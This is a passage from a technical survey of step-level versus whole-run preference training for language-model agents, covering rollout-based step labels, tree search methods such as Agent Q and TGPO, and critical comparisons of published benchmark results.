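$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{5} r(h^w_t,a^w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{5} r(h^l_t,a^l_t)\right).$$

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with a reward for each step. But the loss depends only on the two trajectories' total rewards, so, as in ordinary DPO, the model has to learn from other pairs how to divide each total correctly among the steps.

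The agent then trains with reinforcement learning, for example GRPO. Each step's credit is the usual GRPO credit for the run's outcome plus a second term that compares the step's reward with the average over all steps in the group. Liu and colleagues divide each term by its standard deviation and weight the two equally.

Suppose the group consists of the two sales runs, and the second model has learned step rewards that exactly match the true advantages. The decisive step then stands out, with the June filter getting a credit of about +2.9 and the May filter −3.6. But loading the file still gets −0.9 and printing the first rows +1.1, although neither affects the result. Most of this credit and blame comes from the outcome part, and the step rewards don't remove it.

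Fresh runs can correct some of the second model's errors. If the model wrongly rewards printing the first rows, the agent will print them more often in both failed and successful runs, and new pairs will stop favoring that step. Fresh runs can't correct the reward for an identity check that never affects the outcome, so any reward the second model gives for skipping it arises by chance during training.

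## Labeling steps with rollouts and tree search

Comparing single steps requires a label for each step, but most environments grade only the finished run. Developers can pay people to judge the steps, which is slow and expensive. More often, they return to the point just after a step, let an agent finish the task several times, and use the average outcome as the step's label. *SCAN* (2025), which trains process reward models (PRMs) on such labels, names noise and heavy computation as the method's main problems.

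### Noise in rollout values

Each continuation is a rollout, and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) calls the model that writes it the completer. If $n$ rollouts after history $h$ and action $a$ end with outcomes $R_1,\dots,R_n$, the estimated value of the action is

$$\hat Q(h,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i .$$

The last step of a run needs no rollouts, because the run's own outcome serves as its value.

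With only a few rollouts, the estimates often put two steps in the wrong order. The table gives the exact probabilities for several cases.

| True values of the two steps | Rollouts for each | Ranked correctly | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 20 | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 5 | 50% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 5 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

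If the developer discards ties, about one in five of the remaining pairs in the first row has the wrong label. Five rollouts are far too few to label a step that changes the odds slightly, though they are plenty for one that nearly decides the outcome.

Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring actions from a larger set of candidates adds to the problem. Suppose five actions are equally good, each leading to success half the time, and each gets five rollouts. The highest and lowest estimates will differ by 0.50 on average, so a rule that keeps only pairs with a large gap would keep many of these false preferences. The errors are random, and fresh rollouts would produce different winners, but each round of training uses only one set of rollouts.

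### The cost of labeling a 15-step run

To put a value on every step of a 15-step run, a developer needs five rollouts after each of the first 14 steps, or 70 in total. If the rollouts also finish at step 15, those from step 1 take another 14 steps each, those from step 2 take 13, and so on. The agent therefore writes

$$5 \times (14+13+\dots+1) = 525$$

new steps to label 15 old ones. Scoring one alternative action at each point as well roughly doubles the total. The cost grows with the square of the run's length, so a 60-step coding run would need 8,850 steps.

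These figures assume that the environment can save and restore its state. If it can't, a program has to replay the earlier actions before every rollout, so the environment executes 70 full runs of 15 steps.

In mathematics, OmegaPRM saves rollouts by searching only for the first error in a failed solution. It runs rollouts from a middle step, then searches the later half if any succeed and the earlier half if none do. With five rollouts per test, four tests are enough for 15 steps, so the search takes 20 rollouts instead of 70. This is riskier with agents. An agent may recover from a mistake, so a success from step 8 doesn't prove that the first eight steps were sound. And if the agent succeeds only 30% of the time from a sound position, all five rollouts fail 17% of the time, which sends the search to the wrong half.

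A developer can also train a model to predict rollout values. Xiong and colleagues trained one on 70,000 WebShop actions, then used its predictions in IPR instead of fresh rollouts. The agent kept about 40% to 75% of IPR's advantage over ETO, depending on the base model. Even with fresh rollouts, training time was moderate in WebShop, where expert runs have at most 10 steps. IPR trained for 5.3 hours and ETO for 2.5.

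### IPR's check on WebShop

Xiong and colleagues also measured how often rollout values ranked two actions correctly. They could do this in WebShop because each action opens a new page, which a hand-written rule from earlier research can score. A search results page gets the score of the best product listed on it. A product page gets the best score available under any choice of options, and an order page gets the score of the product the agent selected.

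The rollout values agreed with this rule on up to 82% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random ordering. Accuracy was highest when the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model finished the runs. Using more than five rollouts made little difference.

The training labels are probably less accurate than this, because the test covered only pairs whose estimated values differed by more than 0.35, while IPR's training data for WebShop included pairs with gaps as small as 0.01. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, though. The rule scores a page by the best purchase still available from it, while a rollout value reflects what the agent would probably buy. If the agent tends to choose badly from a page full of good products, the page can have a high score and a low value.

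### Monte Carlo tree search

Spreading rollouts evenly wastes many of them on actions that are clearly good or clearly bad. Monte Carlo tree search uses the results so far to decide where to spend the next rollout. It builds a tree in which the root is the task, each branch is an action, and each node is the history that the actions leading to it have produced. The search repeats four operations:

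- Selection: starting at the root, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a node that it hasn't explored.
- Expansion: the agent proposes several next actions from that node.
- Evaluation: the agent continues from there to the end of the task, and the environment grades the result.
- Value update: the search adds the result to the average of every action on the path back to the root.

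A common selection rule adds a bonus for actions with few visits. In one version, the search picks the action with the largest

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h,a)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. After a rollout with outcome $R$, the update is

$$Q(h,a)\leftarrow\frac{Q(h,a)\,N(h,a)+R}{N(h,a)+1}.$$

After 10 visits to the filter step in the sales task, the search has tried the June filter six times with four successes and the May filter four times with none. It has never tried a third action, checking the column names. With $c=1$, the June filter scores 1.24, the May filter 0.68 and the untried action 1.52, so the search tries the column names next. If that rollout fails, the action's score drops to 1.10 and the search returns to June.

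Tree search is good at finding successful runs, but it complicates the labels. An action that fails in its first rollout may get few others, so the lowest values in the tree are often the least certain. The highest values tend to overestimate the agent's own ability. Once the search has found what works after a step, it steers later visits toward those actions, which raises the step's average value above what the agent would achieve without the search.

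The search is also slow because each choice depends on earlier results. Ji and colleagues say this is the main reason online reinforcement learning seldom uses tree search, since language models run most efficiently when they generate many texts at once. Their method generates a few complete runs in parallel, then starts new branches from randomly chosen steps. A branch requires half as much generation as a complete run on average, so two complete runs and four branches give six outcomes with about the same amount of generation as four complete runs. Each step gets credit according to how well the branches below it did compared with the rest of the tree. Since no search steers these branches, their average outcome is a fair estimate of the agent's own chances, though a noisy one.

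Ordinary tree search also tends to discard the text of a rollout after using its result. *FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) instead adds every step of the rollout to the tree. On a set of hard math problems, it produced 5.88 correct solutions per problem, compared with 3.46 from independent sampling, while using slightly fewer tokens.

### Pairs from sibling branches

Actions that branch from the same node share a history, so any two of them can form a pair for step-level DPO. Methods differ in which of these actions they pair and how much they rely on the estimated values.

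Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, take one node at each depth of the tree and pair its highest-valued next step with its lowest-valued one. They worked on mathematics and science questions, where each step is a piece of written reasoning. To allow for wrong labels, they use the visit counts to soften the loss. If $m$ is $\beta$ times the gap in log-probability ratios for the two steps, the loss is

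$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m)-\alpha\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \alpha=\frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l},$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visits to the chosen and rejected steps.

With nine visits to the chosen step and one to the rejected step, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the loss is lowest when $m$ equals $\log 9$, about 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing $m$. With equal visits, the pair has no effect at the start of training. If the higher-valued step has fewer visits than its sibling, $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 and the first update favors the sibling. This protects against a step that looks good only because its single rollout succeeded.

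Their values combine the correctness of the final answer with the model's own confidence in its work so far. In competition mathematics, that confidence separated right from wrong no better than chance, scoring 0.48 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including a reference answer in the prompt raised the score to 0.77. Giving the search access to correct solutions raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the trained model's accuracy on the competition problems from 32.2% to 34.7%.

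*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVPO, which saves computation by looking only one step ahead. It gives a node a value of 1 if the next step ends in the right answer, −1 if it ends in a wrong one, and 0 if the solution isn't finished. The search then averages these values as usual. This works once the search has reached enough final answers, but before then, the average partly reflects how soon a branch got to the end. For example, a branch with one right answer and one unfinished visit scores 0.5, while a branch with one right answer and nine unfinished visits scores 0.1, although neither has led to a wrong answer.

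In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply tree search to WebShop and to questions that require several searches. They take the run with the highest reward in the tree and pair each of its steps, as the chosen step, with that step's lowest-valued sibling, as the rejected one. They acknowledge that the values are inexact because the number of search iterations is limited, but expect the order of the actions to be more reliable.

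This rule brings back part of the original flaw. If the best run contains a detour, the step that started it still becomes a chosen step, because the rule selects steps by where the run ended. If the rejected sibling is worse than the detour, the pair is ordered correctly, but the data contains no evidence that a third action was better than both.

### Agent Q

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, extended this kind of search and training to live websites. Each node in their tree is a web page together with the agent's earlier actions. On each new page, the agent proposes several actions, and a critic ranks them by repeatedly picking the most useful one left. The critic is the base model with a different prompt.

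The ranking guides the search at first, when few rollouts have finished. It also becomes part of the label, since the final value of an action is the weighted average

$$Q(h,a)=\alpha\,Q_{\text{search}}(h,a)+(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{critic}}(h,a).$$

Two actions on the same page form a pair if the search has explored both and their values differ by more than a threshold. DPO then trains the agent on the single step where the actions differ.

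Putta and colleagues tested the method on OpenTable, a restaurant-booking site where tasks averaged 13.9 steps, about twice as many as in WebShop. GPT-4V judged each booking from the agent's actions and the final screen. The trained agent succeeded in 81.7% of tasks, compared with 75.2% when the labels came from search outcomes alone.

The critic therefore seems to offset some of the noise in sparse rollouts, but it can also introduce bias. If it gives high scores to actions that look useful but rarely help, more rollouts will improve only the search's estimate, and the critic's error will remain in the average.

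### Merging finished runs with TGPO

TGPO builds its tree from a web agent's repeated attempts at each task, without any further rollouts. Chen and colleagues merge the points where different attempts reached the same state. Two states count as the same if their web addresses match after a program removes inessential parts, and either the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed or the screenshots have identical fingerprints.

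Merging exposes contradictions in whole-run labels. In the paper's example, an agent must search for Coca-Cola, sort the results by price and add the first item to the cart. In two runs, it clicks the sort button in the same state, but one run later fails, so the same correct click gets opposite labels. Chen and colleagues report such conflicts in 38.71% of the data from Online-Mind2Web and 26.95% of the data from C-WebShop, their own set of 50 shopping tasks on a Chinese site.

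These contradictions can average out over enough pairs, but the figures show that they affect a large part of real data, and a web agent may attempt each task only a few times.

TGPO doesn't estimate the chance of success in each merged state. It gives an action a total reward made up of four parts:

- up to 1 for progress toward the goal, which the method multiplies by a weight between 2 and 5
- −1 if the agent returns to an earlier state
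- 1 if a vision-language model confirms that the action had the intended effect on the page
- 1 if the action has a valid format

The progress reward is the length of the shortest route divided by the sum of the steps taken so far and the fewest steps still needed. If the shortest route has 6 steps, an action that leaves the agent 3 steps from the goal gets 1 if the agent has taken 3 steps, and 0.75 if it has taken 5. The reward therefore clearly penalizes a reversible mistake that hardly changes the outcome. But the estimate of the remaining steps comes from the tree, so one successful run is enough to make a state look close to the goal, even if nine other runs from that state failed.

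At each state, TGPO labels the higher-rewarded action as chosen. It multiplies the pair's loss by the gap between the two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards at that state. Chen and colleagues want this weight to focus training on the decisions that matter most. However, when a state has only two recorded actions, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the weight is always 2, regardless of how much the decision matters.

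### Verified critical steps

CSO runs rollouts only from steps where a model's scores suggest a mistake. Li and colleagues start with the agent's failed runs. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acts as the expert and proposes five alternative actions. The same model serves as the PRM, using a written rubric to score the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.

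The agent then takes a high-scoring alternative and tries to finish the task without help. If it gets the right answer, the alternative becomes the chosen step and the original action becomes the rejected one. The data therefore excludes any expert action from which the agent can't reach the right answer.

Li and colleagues removed each filter in turn and tested the trained agent on the 103 text-only GAIA questions.

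| Filters | Pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| PRM and verification | 671 | 49.5% |
| Verification only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| PRM only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Verification raised the score more than the PRM filter did. Adding verification to the filter raised the score by about six questions with one-sixth as many pairs. Adding the filter to verification raised it by about one question, so the filter's main benefit is to reduce the number of rollouts. The PRM's quality may still matter, since accuracy on the easiest 39 questions fell from 61.5% to 53.3%, or about three questions, when GPT-4.1 did the scoring instead of Claude.

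But a single success is weak evidence that a step was critical. Suppose the agent had a 40% chance of success after its original action and was unlucky, and each of the five alternatives has the same chance. If the agent tries all five, at least one succeeds 92% of the time, and the step is labeled critical even though the choice of action made no difference. If the chance is 5%, this happens 23% of the time. Rerunning the original action would reveal many of these cases, but CSO never does this.

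The filter still improves the data on average because an alternative with a 60% chance of success is three times as likely to pass as one with a 20% chance. The false alarms also do limited damage because each pair covers only one step.

### How the completer affects the label

A rollout value depends on both the step and the model that finishes the run. After the May filter in the sales task, a model that never rechecks its data always fails, so the filter has a value of 0. A stronger model might notice the mistake half the time and make no other errors, which would give the same filter a value of 0.5.

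The agent's own rollouts are useful for preference training because they show which actions help it now, so CSO uses the current agent. IPR uses the imitation-trained agent as a fixed completer, so in later rounds the values describe an earlier version of the agent. A fixed completer may still be acceptable, because Jia and colleagues proved that advantages under any fixed policy lead to the same best agent. But their proof requires accurate values and an agent that maximizes the total over the whole run, while these methods compare noisy values at separate steps.

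The choice matters more if the developer wants to know whether a step is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on labels from three sources. For the rollout labels, they generated eight completions per step and marked a step wrong only if all eight failed. They tested each PRM on finding the first error in a solution and on picking the best of eight solutions to a problem. The F1 score for finding errors combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

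| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels were the worst for finding errors but the best, by a small margin, for picking solutions, which the researchers graded by the final answer alone. A good estimate of future success should produce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an estimate differs from a judgment of whether the current step is correct.

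The weakness was greatest on hard problems. On grade-school questions, the PRM trained on rollouts was better at finding errors than the one trained on human labels. On olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH dataset, it marked only 54.4% of fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 86.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. This is probably because the completer often fails on hard problems even when the steps so far are correct, so those steps are labeled as wrong. Steps in long agent tasks could be mislabeled for the same reason.

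Zhang and colleagues combined the two sources of labels by keeping only the solutions in which the rollouts and the judge model agreed on the location of the first error, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

### Returning to an earlier state

Simulated stores and households are easy to reset, but live sites often aren't. The agent may have sent an email or made a payment, and going back to the previous page doesn't undo either action. Putta and colleagues warn that this limits the sites where Agent Q can safely explore. They suggest additional safety critics and human supervision during training.

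Zhai and colleagues search only during training, when the environment can return to earlier states. They use the resulting pairs to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model that scores actions. After training, the agent proposes several actions and takes the one with the highest score, without undoing any.

Even when an agent only reads, its environment may change between the original run and the rollout. The GAIA agents in the CSO experiments use live web search. If a query returns a better page the second time, the new branch may succeed for reasons unrelated to the alternative action. Rerunning the original action at about the same time would control for both this and ordinary luck. TGPO never has to restore an earlier state, but it can compare only actions that the agent happened to try in states it reached more than once.

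### Blind spots inherited from the outcome

Better estimates of success don't help with behavior that the outcome label can't distinguish, such as skipping an identity check that never affects the grade. Step labels can even favor lucky guesses more than whole-run labels do. Suppose one sampled action answers "Lisbon" without searching, and Lisbon is correct. That action ends the run, so its value is exactly 1. Searching first has a value of only 0.8 if careful work succeeds 80% of the time, and another guess, "Madrid", has a value of 0. The average over all guesses would show that guessing is unreliable, but a method that pairs the highest-valued sibling with the lowest ignores that average, leaves out the careful search, and trains the agent to prefer "Lisbon" to "Madrid".

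Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on math solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. A PRM trained on an open dataset of rollout labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of cases, averaged over four sets of problems. The same base model, trained on human labels instead, found it in 38.2%. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger set of solutions where rollouts and a judge model agreed, reached 53.9%.

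FastMCTS uses a language model to check the intermediate steps of its solutions and exclude guessed answers. For agents, a coded rule can check requirements that a program can recognize, such as an identity check before a refund. These checks apply to the step itself, so they can reject a bad step even when every rollout from it succeeds.

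## Head-to-head comparisons of trajectory-level and step-level training

Published comparisons use benchmarks that grade only the end result, so they can show whether step-level labels help agents succeed more often, but not whether those labels reduce rule violations. The effects on success vary widely. In one test, training on step-level pairs ruined the agent's performance. In others, it made no difference or raised the score by up to 11 points.

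The table lists experiments that used both kinds of label with the same base model and stored runs. Scores are average rewards or success rates out of 100, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Base model | Test tasks | Source of step labels | Seeds | Whole-run labels | Step-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, WebShop | Llama-2-7B | 200 | Final reward after the step | Not stated | 67.4 (ETO) | 8.3, or 62.8 after retuning |
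| Xiong and colleagues, three benchmarks | Llama-2-7B | 674 | Five rollouts per step | Not stated | 66.4 (ETO) | 69.4 (IPR) |
| Xiong and colleagues, WebShop, both with an SFT term | Llama-2-7B | 200 | Five rollouts per step | Not stated | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, the same three benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 674 | Five rollouts per step or segment | 3 | 63.47 ± 0.47 (ETO) | 63.82 ± 0.69 (IPR), 67.28 ± 0.47 (HPL) |
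| Li and colleagues, GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 103 | Claude's scores, outcomes or both | 3 runs | 38.9 (ETO) | 38.9 (Step-DPO), 44.6 (IPR), 49.5 (CSO) |
| Li and colleagues, XBench-DeepSearch | Qwen3-8B | 100 | As above | 3 runs | 22.0 (ETO) | 25.0 (Step-DPO), 24.0 (IPR), 29.0 (CSO) |
| Chen and colleagues, Online-Mind2Web | Qwen3-14B | 300 | Tree of merged runs | Not stated | 27.1 (KTO) | 34.4 (KTO-Tree) |
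| Chen and colleagues, C-WebShop | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50 | Tree of merged runs | Not stated | 72.9 (KTO) | 77.6 (KTO-Tree) |

IPR and HPL normally use both whole-run pairs and step-level comparisons. Only the third row shows IPR without the whole-run pairs. KTO, in the last two rows, labels single examples as desirable or undesirable instead of using pairs.

The results in the first three rows are from 2024 and use a long-outdated model. They still matter because later papers cite them as evidence for or against step-level training.

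### Step labels that make the agent worse

Song and colleagues made step-level pairs for ETO by having their agent take over at each point in an expert's run and judging its next action by the final reward. Training on these pairs with the same learning rate and $\beta$ as whole-run training lowered the average WebShop reward from 63.1 after imitation to 8.3. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the reward to 62.8. Training on a mixture of whole-run and step-level pairs reached 64.3, below the 67.4 from whole-run pairs alone.

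They suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate to label a single action. The retuned result is also hard to interpret. A low learning rate and a high $\beta$ both keep the agent close to the imitation model, so a score of 62.8 may mean only that training changed very little. The experiment shows that careless step labels can destroy an agent's skills, but two settings are too few to show that whole-run pairs are better.

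The GAIA results also suggest that label quality matters more than having a label for every step. The Step-DPO baseline there, which is not the mathematics method of that name, trains on every step using scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It matched ETO at 38.9%, with a gain on the easiest questions and none on the harder ones. CSO used the same scorer but kept only alternatives from which the agent went on to reach the right answer. It scored 49.5%, or 11 more questions out of 103.

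### IPR's lead over ETO

In Xiong and colleagues' own test, IPR averaged 3.0 points more than ETO and led on WebShop, InterCodeSQL and both ALFWorld test sets. With three other base models, it led by 2.3 to 5.8 points on WebShop and InterCodeSQL. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck, but the finer pairs aren't the only possible cause.

IPR and ETO used different learning rates, and only IPR had an SFT term. IPR also trained for more rounds. After its first round, it was behind ETO by 3.8 points on WebShop, 0.6 on InterCodeSQL and 3.7 on unseen ALFWorld tasks. It overtook ETO in the second round on InterCodeSQL and in the third on the other two.

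Xiong and colleagues report each method's best round. If they chose it by test score, both reported scores are too high. For example, if five rounds were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the best of the five would overstate the agent's ability by 2.3 points on average. The actual overstatement is probably smaller because all rounds use the same test tasks, so their errors are not independent.

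Xiong and colleagues report ETO scores for WebShop and ALFWorld that match the original ETO paper's to the decimal, so they may have copied the scores instead of retraining ETO. Their imitation model scored 60.2 on WebShop, while the one used for the original ETO result scored 63.1. If they did copy the scores, IPR started from a weaker model than ETO did on WebShop.

The experiment that removed parts of IPR's loss gives a fairer comparison. Combining the SFT term with only step-level pairs beat combining it with only whole-run pairs by 3.8 points on WebShop, 1.3 on InterCodeSQL and 2.2 on unseen ALFWorld tasks. With 200 test tasks or fewer on each benchmark, a single score can have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so none of these differences is convincing by itself. The step-level version also had information the whole-run version lacked, from rollouts that tested each of its decisions.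 Since IPR compares everything after the decision, the experiment provides little evidence about pairs of single actions.

Gao and colleagues later ran both methods on newer models with three seeds. IPR's lead shrank to 0.35 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.06 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The standard error of the larger lead is about 0.5 points, so neither result shows that the methods differ.

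The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues' protocol collects data only once, and in the original experiment IPR also had no lead after its first round. Step-level pairs may help mainly when the agent keeps collecting new ones. IPR led ETO by 1.7 points on the household tasks in *STeCa*, which falls between the two papers' results.

### Curricula and stronger teachers

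HPL beat IPR by 3.46 points in the same rerun, far more than the variation between seeds. But three-quarters of that lead came from ALFWorld, where HPL was 9.5 points ahead on familiar tasks and 6.0 on unseen ones. Its lead in average reward was only 1.0 point on WebShop and 1.5 on InterCode-SQL. The overall average counts each of these two benchmarks twice, once by reward and once by success rate.

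Besides segment-level pairs, HPL adds an easy-to-hard curriculum and uses GPT-4o to divide the runs into segments. GPT-4o's contribution seems modest, since cutting the runs into groups of three steps, without an outside model, scored 66.29, compared with 67.28 for GPT-4o's division.

The curriculum matters more. In a separate test that didn't average over seeds, HPL scored 67.81 with the curriculum and 65.30 when it trained on all segments from the start. The lower score is 1.5 points above IPR's average, so the order of the data could account for more than half of HPL's lead with this model. With the smaller model, HPL still led by about 2 points without the curriculum. The segments also give HPL more training pairs than IPR, and no experiment controls for that.

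CSO's lead on GAIA may partly reflect what the agent learned from Claude, which answered 62.1% of these questions correctly by itself. When Li and colleagues took both sides of each pair from the agent, CSO still answered four more questions correctly than ETO, which trained on the expert's whole runs. But even in this version, they used Claude's scores to help choose which steps to train on.

Claude's judgment also helped without further training. On the 39 easiest questions, having Claude pick the best of five candidate actions at each step raised the agent's score by 10 points to 56.2%. That nearly matches the 56.4% that IPR reached through training and is two questions short of CSO. Much of the gain from either training or selection may therefore come from having a good judge of actions.

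Sampling error limits all of these comparisons. A score near 50% on 103 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. Repeating the test three times reduces the random variation from web results and model sampling, but not the error from which questions are in the benchmark.

The agents answer the same questions, so the uncertainty in the difference between two agents depends on how many questions only one of them gets right. CSO leads IPR by five questions. If CSO alone got 15 questions right and IPR alone got 10, that lead would equal one standard error. CSO's 11-question lead over ETO would be about two standard errors if the split were 20 to 9. On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 web research questions, CSO beat the imitation model by six questions, while ETO and IPR each scored within one question of the imitation model.

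Tuning can shift scores by similar amounts. Li and colleagues tested CSO on GAIA itself with different numbers of alternatives per step, and it scored 46.6% with three and 49.6% with five or seven. They also describe their IPR baseline in two ways. In one place they say it takes good steps from successful runs and bad steps from failed runs, and in another they attribute its results to rewards estimated from rollouts. These could be quite different methods, so the gap between CSO and IPR is hard to interpret.

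Agent Q's restaurant-booking test doesn't help here. It compared step-level pairs with and without a critic's scores, so it says nothing about whole-run pairs.

### What step labels cost

Gao and colleagues counted calls to the language model while generating ALFWorld data for their smaller agent. The table shows how many calls each kind of pair required.

| Pairs | Model calls | Generation time |
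|---|---|---|
| Whole runs (ETO) | 30,000 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Step-level (IPR) | 750,000 | 6 hours 13 minutes |
| Segments (HPL, divided by GPT-4o) | 221,000 | 3 hours 21 minutes |

HPL trains on all three kinds, so its full dataset takes about a million calls, more than 30 times as many as ETO's. Training took less than half an hour for every method. Resetting the environment, not running the model, took most of the generation time.

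None of the comparisons gave the whole-run method as much compute as the step-level method. With the compute IPR used for its step labels, ETO could have collected 25 times as many runs. Extra runs reduce noise, though they wouldn't remove the bias from pairing an expert's runs with the agent's failures.

CSO looks much cheaper because it runs rollouts only from selected steps. Li and colleagues estimate the tokens that each method needs per round, beyond those for the agent's own runs:

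- Step-DPO uses 141 million tokens to score every step.
- CSO uses 168 million to score the steps and verify the alternatives.
- ETO uses 212 million to sample expert runs.

The cost comparison has no figure for IPR, the strongest baseline on GAIA. ETO's cost disappears if the developer already has expert runs from the imitation stage. The description of CSO's cost leaves out generating the five expert alternatives at each step, so the full cost may be higher. Token counts also don't reflect differences in price, since a token from Claude costs far more than one from an 8-billion-parameter agent.

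### The misread TGPO figure

TGPO succeeded on 38.4% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 34.0% for DPO. On C-WebShop, TGPO scored 78.6% and DPO scored 72.1%. Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses the C-WebShop result to argue against pairing whole runs, which it says lowers the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues gave their DPO baseline step-level labels from the same tree that TGPO uses, and both methods started from the SFT model. The 6.5-point gap is therefore between two step-level methods, and TGPO's weighting of pairs by their difference in reward is a more likely cause than step-level labels. On C-WebShop, the gap amounts to only about three tasks.

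The same paper compares whole-run labels with step labels only once, by testing KTO against KTO-Tree. Step labels raised success by 7.3 points on Online-Mind2Web and 4.7 on C-WebShop. The Online-Mind2Web gain is nearly twice its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, and the C-WebShop gain amounts to two or three tasks.

This supports Verma's advice to assign credit to steps, but the evidence is for KTO, not for DPO on pairs of whole runs. It also may not isolate the effect of finer credit assignment, because KTO-Tree's labels may have drawn on the vision-language model checks that TGPO uses. If so, they contained information that the outcome labels didn't.

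### Step-level credit in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning provides better-controlled evidence, because some methods can assign credit to steps without any extra data. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, compared GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same credit, with four methods that compare steps from different runs:

- GiGPO compares actions that different runs took at the same observation, and adds this to the whole-run credit.
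- HGPO also takes into account how much recent history the runs share.
- G2PO links the observations into a graph and estimates values from it.
- CCPO, their own method, gives more weight to steps with similar histories and adds credit for progress over the next two steps.

In each of 150 iterations, the agent attempted 16 tasks eight times each, for a total of 19,200 runs. Most settings were the same for all five methods, though HGPO had a longer step limit on WebShop. The table gives success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5 models.

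| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.3% | 56.5% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| GiGPO | 83.9% | 67.4% | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| HGPO | 89.1% | 65.4% | 95.8% | 77.6% |
| G2PO | 94.0% | 71.6% | 94.0% | 72.4% |
| CCPO | 96.9% | 68.8% | 97.4% | 79.4% |
| CCPO with whole-run credit added | 91.9% | 75.0% | 94.3% | 78.4% |

All the step-level methods beat GRPO on ALFWorld, by 8.6 to 21.6 points. With 140 test tasks, most of these gains are well beyond sampling error. A teacher can't explain the gains, because no stronger model supplied actions or labels, and neither can additional rollouts.

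The WebShop results are weaker, especially for the larger model, where the changes range from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 6.5. Standard deviations across seeds there are mostly between 3 and 4 points. Han and colleagues report that the smaller agent's successful runs averaged 8.7 steps in ALFWorld and 5.1 in WebShop. Whole-run credit does less harm in shorter runs, which could explain part of the difference.

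Adding whole-run credit back to CCPO did not always improve on step-level credit alone. For the smaller model, it lowered ALFWorld success by 5.0 points and raised WebShop success by 6.2 points. For the larger model, it lowered success on both.

Results also depend heavily on how step credit is calculated. CCPO normally compares a step only with steps from other runs. When Han and colleagues also included other steps from the same run, WebShop success fell from 75.0% to 56.0%, about the same as GRPO, so poor step scoring removed the whole benefit, as it did in the ETO test.

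The size of these gains is uncertain for two reasons. CCPO's progress term also favors steps near the end of a successful run, so it may reward speed as well as good decisions. The reported variation is also sometimes suspiciously small. For the smaller model, HGPO's score on ALFWorld's cleaning tasks has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, even though there are only 27 such tasks and each is worth 3.7 points. The three seeds may apply only to evaluation, not to training.

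The study includes no preference-trained agent, but Gao and colleagues tested such agents using the same Qwen models, also on 140 familiar ALFWorld tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ETO solved 72.6% of the tasks and HPL solved 82.6%. GRPO with whole-run credit came close to HPL at 82.0%, and the online step-level methods did better than both HPL and GRPO. The comparison is rough because the online agents could take 50 steps and the preference-trained agents only 30.

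On WebShop, the agents trained on stored preference pairs succeeded on about a third of tasks, and the agents trained online succeeded on about three-quarters. The step limits and test tasks differed here too, but a gap of about 40 points suggests that whether agents train on stored pairs or online can matter more than how finely the labels divide credit.

This reverses the results from 2024, when Xiong and colleagues found that PPO, an online method that trains a separate value model, averaged 42.0, far below the 60.6 from imitation alone. Rewarding individual steps raised PPO's average to 64.8, a much larger gain than DPO got from step-level pairs. PPO's score on WebShop, however, stayed almost the same. The benchmarks have also aged. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 96.4% of the ALFWorld tasks in Han and colleagues' test without training on them, so ALFWorld now mainly measures how well a method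 can train a small model.

### An experiment to isolate finer credit

A fair test of preference pairs would hold the data fixed and change only how the loss assigns credit. A researcher could start with one imitation-trained agent, sample several of its own runs per task, branch from many points in them and let the agent finish every branch. Each branch joined to its earlier history is also a complete run. The same collection of runs can therefore supply three training sets:

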